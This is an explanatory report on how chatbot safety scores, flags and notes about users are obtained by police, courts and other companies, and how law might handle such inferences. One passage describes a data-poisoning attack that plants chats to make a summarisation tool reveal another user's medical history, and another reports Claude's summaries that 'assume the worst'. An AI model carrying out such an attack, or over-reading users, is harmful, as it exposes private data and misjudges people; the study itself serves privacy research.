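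*Wilson* also shows that an unexplained flag may do little to support a warrant. Apart from the officer's description of the images, the warrant application stated only that Google had become aware of suspected abuse images, without explaining how it had detected or classified them. The government did not contest that the application would fail without the description. An application that quoted only the novelist's note would have a similar weakness. Police would hardly need the note if the chat named a real target and they confirmed that the user had bought a gun.

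Police could also use flags to find suspects. In 2025, federal investigators knew a suspect only by an online username, but the suspect had told an undercover investigator that he or she had asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek. The investigators obtained a warrant for the account that had sent this prompt. Police could similarly ask a company for every account in a town that it had given a high violence score in the week before an attack. The novelist could then become a suspect because of the company's mistaken score.

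*Chatrie* didn't settle whether such a "reverse" warrant is reasonable. OpenAI's policy requires a legal demand to identify the accounts unambiguously, and a demand for all accounts with certain scores would not do that. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer answer demands for every phone in an area. Deleting scores early would protect chatbot users in a similar way.

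### The EU's e-Evidence Regulation

Since 18 August 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has let authorities in one member state order a provider's office or legal representative in another to produce data directly. It divides data into four categories.

| Category | Examples from a chatbot account | Who may issue or approve the order | For which crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriber data | Name, email address, payment details | A prosecutor, judge or court | Any |
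| Data needed only to identify a user | Internet address and time of access | A prosecutor, judge or court | Any |
| Traffic data | Times, length and location of use | A judge or court | Generally those with a maximum sentence of at least three years |
| Content data | Prompts, replies and files | A judge or court | Generally those with a maximum sentence of at least three years |

Content data is any digital data, such as text or images, that isn't subscriber or traffic data, so the novelist's note counts as content by default. A score might qualify as traffic data, which includes information a provider's system generates to give context about the service. But the police would have to meet the same conditions to obtain traffic data as content data. The Regulation therefore avoids the risk under American law that a score is easier to obtain than the chat.

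A provider normally has ten days to comply with an order, or eight hours in an emergency such as an imminent threat to someone's life. For traffic and content data, the issuing authority must usually also notify an authority in the provider's country, which can refuse the order on grounds such as a manifest breach of fundamental rights. Eight hours may not be enough time to check a disputed note, so if the order covers both the note and the chat, the provider should send them together.

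An order to preserve data lasts 60 days and can be extended by 30. The Regulation covers only data the provider has already stored when it receives the order, so police can't use it to make a company run a new assessment of a user.

It is uncertain whether the Regulation covers chatbots. It applies to services that let users communicate with each other, and to those that store or process users' data if storage is a defining component. ChatGPT and Claude store chats and files, but a court could decide that their defining component is answering prompts. If so, police would have to rely on national law and older forms of cooperation between states.

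### How many requests companies receive

The table combines OpenAI's reports for late 2024 and late 2025, the latest figures from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, and Anthropic's report for late 2025.

| Company and period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
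| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

Requests to OpenAI for content and for non-content data each rose about elevenfold between late 2024 and early 2026. In late 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 content requests, 146 of 224 non-content requests and one of ten emergency requests. Anthropic provided data for both of the content requests it received and for seven of the 20 others. It also received seven requests to preserve data. Neither company reports a separate figure for requests that include scores, flags or notes.

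Companies send the authorities far more on their own initiative or under a duty to report than in response to demands. OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. In the following quarter, it voluntarily made 200 or more referrals to the police, which exceeded the number of content requests it received in the previous six months.

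### Private lawsuits

In a custody dispute, a parent might ask a chatbot company whether it has ever flagged the other parent for self-harm. The Stored Communications Act generally bars providers from disclosing the contents of communications, and Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* explains that this ban also applies in private lawsuits. But the Act lets providers give non-content records to anyone except the government. If a flag is only a record, the parent could subpoena it from the company but couldn't get the chat that might explain it the same way. This is another reason to treat flags as contents.

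Users have limited protection when a court considers their chats relevant. Best Lawyers describes a Manhattan ruling that attorney-client privilege did not protect a defendant's conversations with Claude. In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, Judge Sidney Stein rejected the company's objection that handing over 20 million chat logs would violate users' privacy. According to the National Law Review, Stein distinguished the logs from wiretapped phone calls because users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI.

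When the company itself is sued, the plaintiffs can seek its internal safety assessments as well as the chats. American courts generally allow discovery of material that is relevant, proportionate to the case and not privileged. In the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, any scores on Van Rootselaar's account, reviewers' notes and messages about whether to call the police could be central evidence of what OpenAI knew in June 2025.

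Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025) reports that Judge Wang, in the copyright litigation, ordered OpenAI to hand over internal messages after finding that most of the requested documents did not qualify as legal advice. Similarly, a safety team can probably withhold a lawyer's advice on a duty to report, but its discussion of whether a user is dangerous doesn't become legal advice just because a lawyer receives a copy.

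Evidence filed in court may also become public. The Canadian Press reports that Corley refused to seal all of Van Rootselaar's chats, partly because the media had already published many of them. She ordered their release on 8 December, with narrow redactions and an exception for chats about weapons and explosives. Her order concerned chats, but the families could make similar arguments for publishing reviewers' notes. A user whom the company flagged by mistake would have a better case for keeping their name out of the file.

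Companies may record less of their reasoning if they expect it to come out in discovery, just as Dutch immigration officers wrote less once applicants could read their analysis. That would protect the company in a lawsuit but make it harder for the novelist to show how the mistake happened.

### Whether users learn of a demand

American authorities don't have to tell a provider's customers when they obtain records about them, or when they use a warrant to get the contents of their communications. The provider can usually tell them unless a court order forbids it. Kris (2026), in *Data Proxies for the Stored Communications Act*, points out that such an order can prevent customers from asserting their legal rights. Kris proposes letting customers appoint an independent "data proxy" in advance to act for them.

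For civil requests, OpenAI (2026) promises to notify users before disclosing data, "where legally possible and appropriate". Under the e-Evidence Regulation, the authority that issued the order must inform the person without undue delay, but it can postpone or omit the notice where national law allows, for example to protect an investigation.

Even a prompt notice may not be enough if it mentions only "account data". The novelist also needs to know that the police have the note in order to send them the manuscript.

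## Whether inferences deserve stricter handling than raw logs

If the police or another company receives the note about the crime novelist without the chat, they see the model's conclusion without the words it was based on. The GDPR has no general rule for this problem. It treats both the log and the note as personal data, and applies stricter rules only to certain kinds of data and uses, such as health data and automated decisions. Lawmakers could instead require companies to handle inferences more strictly than logs, or allow them to handle inferences less strictly.

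### The case for stricter rules

A log contains what the user chose to type, whereas an inference can add something the user never disclosed. Tech Policy Press' *AI Privacy and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* describes a 2024 study in which researchers asked GPT-4 to guess where a Reddit user lived from a post about a bad intersection on their commute. The study showed that language models can work out personal details from such ordinary text. A chatbot company may have months of chats to work with. If a user asks about insomnia, then debts, then life insurance, a model might write that they are suicidal even though they never said so.

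An inference also loses its context when it leaves the company. A careful reader of the novelist's chat can catch the mistake because the chat mentions a character in a book, but the note refers only to "the user". A police officer may trust the note because the company has seen everything the novelist typed. Once it is in a police file, it could affect how officers treat the novelist for years, even if nobody brings a charge.

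Model-written descriptions can exaggerate, too. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns researchers that the descriptions from its analysis tool sometimes "assume the worst". The tool's instructions encourage Claude to describe harmful behaviour clearly, and Claude tends to name a problem when asked to look for one. It may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". Claude also answers questions that don't apply if they have no "not applicable" option. In Anthropic's hypothetical example, it decides that a user dislikes running because the user asked for book recommendations. The warnings concern descriptions of groups of chats, but a model writing a safety note about one user could make the same mistakes.

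Stricter rules for inferences, such as the right to reasonable inferences that Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed, would add protection during and after analysis, the stages where Wachter considered the GDPR weakest.

### The case for equal rules

Anyone who holds the log can cheaply produce the inference again. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) estimated that Clio, Anthropic's system for analysing chats, could process 100,000 conversations for $48.81, about a twentieth of a cent each. If a law made the company delete the note about the novelist but let it keep the chat, the company could have a new note within seconds. A better model might later infer even more from the same text. On this view, lawmakers who care about inferences should protect the log, because every inference comes from it.

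The argument works for the company but not for the people the company informs. A parent who receives an alert doesn't have the log, and neither does a police officer who receives only a note. The argument also fails once the company has deleted the log, because nobody can then reproduce or check the judgment.

Deleting the note would help even inside the company. A reviewer who wanted a new one would have to go back to the chat, probably with a newer model, and the novelist would get a second chance to be read correctly.

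### The case for looser rules, and Clio

Staff may learn a great deal about the novelist's life from the chats, but almost nothing from a score of 0.87. Inferences can protect privacy because a company that could use only logs would need its staff to read more of them. Strict rules on inferences could therefore expose more conversations to human readers.

Clio is the best-documented example. For each chat, a model answers a set question, such as what the user wants done, and leaves out private details. The system groups similar answers and discards groups with too few users or chats. A model then writes a title and summary for each remaining group, and another check removes summaries that contain private information. Analysts see only the groups. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private data in the final groups.

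Clio also helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. None of the individual chats broke the rules, so a person reading them one at a time would probably have missed the pattern. Staff opened chats only after a suspicious group had appeared.

When Anthropic uses Clio for safety, it drops the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and staff can link the results to individual accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* confirms that this is a different version and that only a small number of authorised staff can see its results. The evidence that the research version protects privacy therefore doesn't cover the safety version, which can lead to a ban.

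Tamkin and colleagues acknowledged that Clio cannot determine a user's intentions for certain, and said that Anthropic did not automatically ban anyone based on its groups alone. They also used Clio to look for mistakes by Anthropic's safety classifiers. The classifiers often wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures and requests for help with a CV. They also missed some fiction that broke Anthropic's rules, flagging only 60% of chats in a group about writing an "uncensored novel" with extreme sexual and violent content. The comparison treated another model's ratings as the truth, so it is better evidence of where two automated judgments differ than of which one is right.

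In August 2026, Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* announced that the company had renamed the research tool Anthropic Insights and let three outside groups run studies with it. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations. The researchers never saw the chats, which protected users but made errors hard to catch. Some questions that had worked on a public set of chats produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations.

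Researchers disagree about how well the tool protects privacy. Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the published results, and they could not. But *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that an outsider who planted chats in a copy of the system could make its summaries reveal another user's medical history. The attack succeeded in up to 65% of cases with invented medical chats, though it reached fewer chats when the system processed more. Anthropic considers planting chats in the real system possible but "so difficult that it is far out of proportion to the reward". Annamalai and colleagues reply that the Imperial audit did not test this kind of attacker, and that giving outsiders access gives such an attacker a motive. Summaries keep human readers out of users' chats, but a company shouldn't assume that the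 summaries are anonymous.

The main argument for handling inferences more strictly than raw logs is that they may be wrong and are hard to check on their own, so relying on one does more damage than relying on a log. However, a log does more damage if it leaks, because it contains so much, and this is the argument for looser rules on inferences. It therefore makes sense to have stricter rules on the accuracy and use of inferences, while guarding the secrecy of logs at least as closely as that of inferences.

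### Whether inferring a private fact violates privacy

Philosophers disagree about whether someone can violate your privacy just by drawing a conclusion from information they obtained properly. *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* (Mainz, 2022) argues that they cannot. In Mainz's example, Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis. Smith doesn't know that dialysis implies kidney failure, which he would rather keep private. Tom infers the kidney failure from what Smith told him and what he learned about kidneys from a textbook, and he obtained both pieces of information properly.

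Mainz calls this the Inference Principle and compares it to Robert Nozick's theory of justice, in which a distribution of goods is just if it arose by just steps from a just starting point. If every step towards a conclusion is legitimate, it is hard to see how reaching it could violate anyone's rights. Otherwise, Mainz adds, just having a thought could be a violation. Judith Jarvis Thomson made a similar point in 1975, writing that people can violate privacy by looking or listening but not by simply knowing something.

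Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, take the opposite view. They begin with Samaritans Radar, an app that the suicide prevention charity Samaritans launched in 2014. It scanned public Twitter posts for signs of distress and alerted followers who had signed up, without telling the people who wrote the posts. Samaritans said privacy was not an issue because the posts were public. Many users disagreed, and the charity permanently withdrew the app nine days after launch.

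Rumbold and Wilson argue that people give up privacy only over information they intended to disclose. Their example is Annabel, an actress who publishes her DNA to support research, unaware that it shows she has a rare genetic disorder. A scientist deduces the disorder and tells the newspapers. Annabel did not intend to disclose her illness, so in their view the scientist violates her right to privacy.

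This view has an awkward consequence, which Rumbold and Wilson accept. If Sherlock Holmes met Annabel at a party and made an effort to deduce her illness from her stories, he would infringe her privacy even if he told nobody. Mainz makes the same point with the example of a man who knows that owners of a certain pickup truck usually vote Republican. If a new neighbour wants to keep his politics private, the man would apparently have to avoid finding out which truck the neighbour drives.

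Rumbold and Wilson can answer part of this objection. They accept that people can't always help drawing a conclusion, and nobody has a duty to do the impossible. But a person who can't help learning a secret can still keep it. If you overhear your neighbours arguing, you can avoid listening closely and refrain from repeating what you heard.

This distinction between learning and telling seems more useful for safety review than either side's full theory. Mainz's Inference Principle covers drawing a conclusion and leaves open whether one may publish it. The principle also assumes that the information was obtained legitimately, so a company that shouldn't have had the chat can't rely on it. Mainz also stipulates that the inference is correct, finding it strange that a false belief could violate privacy. If that is right, the novelist's main complaint about the note concerns accuracy and reputation.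 A secretly suicidal user whose state of mind a model infers correctly has a stronger privacy complaint, though saving the user's life may justify the intrusion.

### Contextual integrity

In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) defines privacy as information flowing in ways that fit the norms of a social setting, rather than as secrecy. She calls this theory contextual integrity. A patient's diagnosis, for example, may properly go to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. To judge a flow, one must know the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the conditions on which it passes ("transmission principles").

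Nissenbaum compares data to a food chain, in which companies infer "higher-order" data from lower-order data. She asks whether the privacy norms for the original data are enough for the inferences. In the novelist's case, almost everything about the flow of information changes except whom it is about. The novelist sent a scene from a book to a chatbot for help with writing. If the company refers the case, it sends a suspicion of violence to the police for investigation. Permission for the first flow therefore doesn't settle whether the second is appropriate.

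In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Diamantis objects that the theory would favour companies if courts adopted it. New technologies have no settled norms, so a judge would first have to choose an older setting for comparison, then ask whether departing from its norms serves good purposes. Companies can afford lawyers and experts to argue for a convenient comparison in case after case. Diamantis also cites critics who think different people applying the theory will reach different results, and others who think it neglects vulnerable groups.

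Under the theory, whether a chatbot may report its user depends on the setting it is compared with. Reporting looks outrageous if the chatbot is like a private diary, but a therapist may report some threats, and a shop may watch everyone inside. The theory shows that a referral needs its own justification, but a court would need more specific rules to decide whether the company had one.

### Regulating by harm

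Solove (2024), in *Data Is What Data Does*, would reject a special legal category for inferences. He argues that the categories in sensitive data laws, such as Article 9 of the GDPR, are arbitrary and have blurred edges, and that nearly all personal data can count as sensitive because algorithms can infer sensitive facts from ordinary data. He thinks the law should protect data in proportion to the harm and risk of its use.

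This would suit safety review in one respect, because the harm a score can do depends on how it is used. A score needs little protection if it blocks one answer and is then deleted, but much more if the company attaches it to the novelist's account and sends it to the police. A rule for all inferences would require the same protection in both cases.

Rules based on harm require someone to estimate that harm in advance. A company may not know that a note will end up in a custody dispute five years later, and it has an interest in finding its own practices harmless. Fixed categories are cruder, but users and regulators can check more easily whether a company has followed them. Diamantis's worry about well-funded companies arguing over flexible standards also applies here. A reasonable compromise would be to set fixed, stricter rules for a few risky acts, such as storing a judgment with an account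 or disclosing it, regardless of the judgment's content.

### Whether a belief can wrong someone

Most of the harm in the novelist's case comes from what people do with the note. In *Can Beliefs Wrong?*, Basu (2018) considers whether a belief can itself be a wrong. The idea appeals partly because we care what others think of us. When people we love believe the worst of us, we may feel they owe us an apology for the belief as well as for anything they did because of it. Racism also seems wrong partly because of what the racist believes.

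The usual objection is that only evidence should determine what we believe. Basu gives the example of someone who thinks that Barack Obama is more likely to be a valet than the president. On the orthodox view, if the statistics supported that belief, there would be nothing wrong with the belief itself, though acting on it could still be an injustice. In *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, Basu (2020) distinguishes two possible replies. One is that morality affects whether a belief is justified. The other is that beliefs can wrong people because they are part of our relationships with one another.

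A second objection is that people don't choose their beliefs. Basu describes Kate Nolfi's answer that we can still control what shapes them. A teacher who hides students' names before marking exams prevents a biased belief from forming. A safety team could do something similar by showing reviewers the chat before the model's note.

*There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* separates a belief from the actions and attitudes that surround it, and argues that the belief alone wrongs nobody ("doxastic" means relating to belief). Basu also summarises Mark Schroeder's middle position that a belief wrongs a person only when it is false and diminishes them. The reviewer's belief that the novelist is planning violence meets both conditions.

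Another dispute bears on the difference between a score and a label. Critics ask why a belief can wrong someone if an estimate of probability cannot. *Belief, blame, and inquiry* (2023) answers that forming a belief closes an inquiry, whereas adjusting a probability leaves it open. A reviewer who thinks there is an 8% chance that the novelist is dangerous still has a reason to read on, but one who has accepted that the novelist is planning violence has stopped looking. Whether or not the belief itself is a wrong, a safety file should record a suspicion in a way that keeps the question open.

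### Facts and assessments in police files

The EU's Law Enforcement Directive governs how police and prosecutors handle personal data. Article 7 requires member states to ensure that authorities distinguish, as far as possible, data based on facts from data based on personal assessments. Before passing data on, authorities must check its quality as far as practicable. Where possible, they must add the information a recipient needs to judge how accurate, complete, reliable and current it is. If they have sent incorrect data, they must notify the recipient without delay.

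The directive binds the police who receive a referral but not the company that sends it. If it applied to the company's safety file, the company would have to separate what the novelist typed from what the model concluded. The file would record the classifier's score of 0.87 as a fact and the claim that the novelist is dangerous as an assessment. But the directive requires this separation only "as far as possible", which is a weak requirement, and a reader may still believe a statement marked as an assessment.

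Europol, the EU's police agency, goes further by grading information. A letter shows how reliable the source is, and a number shows how well supported the information is. If the police could not assess the reliability of the company's model or corroborate its note, the note would get an X for the source and a 4, the weakest number, for the information. An officer who saw this grade would know to look for more evidence before acting.

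### Psychotherapy notes

In the United States, the privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) gives special protection to psychotherapy notes, in which a mental health professional records or analyses a counselling conversation. The notes qualify only if the professional keeps them separate from the rest of the medical record. Most uses and disclosures require the patient's written authorisation, with exceptions that include preventing a serious and imminent threat.

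The special protection for psychotherapy notes gives only limited support for handling inferences more strictly than raw logs. It covers detailed notes of what the patient said as well as the therapist's analysis, but excludes summaries of the diagnosis, symptoms, prognosis and treatment plan. Those summaries go into the ordinary record, so a short conclusion such as "major depression" gets only the normal protection for health data. Lawmakers wanted therapists to be able to write freely, but insurers and other doctors need the diagnosis.

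HIPAA's rule on psychotherapy notes doesn't normally cover chatbot companies. A similar rule for safety files would require a company to store detailed notes about chats separately and, outside emergencies, to get the user's permission before sharing them. But HIPAA gives patients no right to see their psychotherapy notes, and that would be a bad model for safety files. A therapist uses the notes mainly to help the patient, whereas a company may use a safety note against the user, who needs to see it to correct it.

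### Credit reporting

The Fair Credit Reporting Act, the US federal law on credit files, is a better model for judgments that can shut people out of a service. Credit agencies must follow reasonable procedures to ensure the greatest possible accuracy. They generally can't report negative information more than seven years old, or bankruptcies more than ten years old, though there are exceptions for large loans and well-paid jobs. These age limits apply only to reporting, so an agency may keep older entries in its own files.

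If a consumer disputes an entry in their credit file, the credit reporting agency must usually investigate free of charge within 30 days. It must correct or delete anything it finds inaccurate or can't verify. If that doesn't resolve the dispute, the consumer can add a short statement to the file. A business that turns someone down because of a credit report must tell them so and name the agency that supplied it.

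The duty to delete what the agency can't verify would help the novelist most, because a disputed score would have to be deleted if the chat needed to verify it was gone. The notice rule would help earlier, because the novelist would learn that a safety judgment was behind the ban. The Act is weaker on scores themselves, since its general right to see one's file doesn't include risk scores, though separate provisions cover credit scores.

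The Act doesn't apply to a company's record of its own dealings with a customer, so it doesn't cover the novelist's file. It could apply to a shared database of banned chatbot users if companies used it to decide whom to accept, but no court seems to have considered that.

### Recording the source and confidence

A company could adopt the best parts of these laws without waiting for a new law. The table shows what the novelist's file might contain if the company separated facts from assessments and recorded the source of each assessment.

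| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Fact | The user asked how a character in a book would carry out an attack |
| Assessment | A model suggested that the user may be planning violence |
| Source | Name and version of the model, date, and the messages it relied on |
| Human review | Under one minute; the reviewer did not read the whole chat |
| Confidence | About 8% of confirmed flags of this type are correct |
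| Evidence against | The chat refers to a fictional character |

The 8% comes from the invented example of a chatbot with 100 million users. A real company would have to measure its own rate, which takes expert time and may be impossible for rare dangers. It shouldn't use the classifier's score of 0.87 instead, because that score applies only to the text. If the company doesn't know how often such notes are right, it should say so in the file.

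Software can easily fill in most of the other fields. The field for contrary evidence may be the most useful, because it makes the model look for an innocent explanation. The model should also be allowed to answer that there is nothing notable, as Anthropic recommends for its research tool.

### Deleting the inference with the log

An inference should expire no later than the log it came from. Someone could then check any remaining inference against its log, and the novelist would not face a score in year three that nobody could explain. Under Anthropic's published retention periods, this rule would reduce the maximum for scores from seven years to two.

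The main drawback of stricter handling is that a company would lose some ability to recognise patterns over many years. To limit that loss, it could keep a short record of each confirmed serious violation, with the messages that prove it, for a longer fixed period.

A careless version of the rule could make privacy worse, because a company could comply by keeping every flagged chat for seven years. Lawmakers or regulators would therefore also have to limit how long companies keep logs. If a reviewer dismisses the flag, the company should delete the score early, but it could keep a copy without the user's identity for engineers to test the classifier.

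### Separate storage

Keeping safety notes apart from ordinary account records prevents a billing assistant from seeing that the company once suspected the novelist of planning an attack. It also limits the damage from a leak. Engineers have to build and maintain another system, which is a modest cost for a large company.

A greater danger is that separate storage leaves the note disconnected from the conversation. The company should keep the note out of the general account profile but link it to the conversation, so that an authorised reviewer always opens the two together. Staff who answer access requests must also search the separate system.

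### Limits on sharing flags between companies

A dangerous user banned by one chatbot company can move to another. Sharing flags could prevent this, and companies already share some information about abuse. Through Lantern, a programme that an industry group called the Tech Coalition started in 2023, they exchange signals about accounts that break their child safety rules. The signals are leads for a company's own investigation and do not prove abuse.

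One company's mistake about the novelist could spread to others. A second company might close the novelist's account because the first one did, and a third might treat two bans as stronger evidence than one, although both came from the same misread chapter. American banks have a comparable system in ChexSystems, an agency that records problems with past accounts. A bad entry can make it hard to open an account at another bank, but the Fair Credit Reporting Act at least gives the customer a way to dispute it.

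In the EU, both companies would need a legal ground for the exchange. Under the SCHUFA judgment, the company that supplied the flag could itself be making an automated decision, even if it called the flag only a signal.

Companies should share only violations that a person has confirmed by reading the chat, and only for serious harms such as child abuse or a credible threat to life. They should send the evidence or a precise description of the act, with an expiry date, and pass on corrections. The recipient should investigate before it acts. These limits would slow the response to an attacker who switches services quickly, so companies might reasonably allow faster sharing in an emergency. They would have no reason to share scores for violence in general, or any finding that a user is at risk of self-harm. The flag on the novelist should not leave the first company, because nobody there has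 established that the novelist did anything wrong.

### Human approval before disclosure

Before a company voluntarily discloses a judgment about a user, a trained person should read the relevant conversation and approve the disclosure. This takes time, which matters when someone may be about to die. But OpenAI's target for Trusted Contact alerts shows that a review can be quick, and at about two police referrals a day, a large company could have two people read each case.

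Approval of a disclosure is worth little if the reviewer merely agrees with the model. The reviewer should therefore read the chat and write down a conclusion before opening the note.

A reviewer can't refuse a valid disclosure order from a court or the police, but can still check that the company sends no more than the order requires and mark the note as a model's assessment. When a referral is voluntary, the reviewer could stop the novelist's case after finding the character's name, the plot and the previous chapter.
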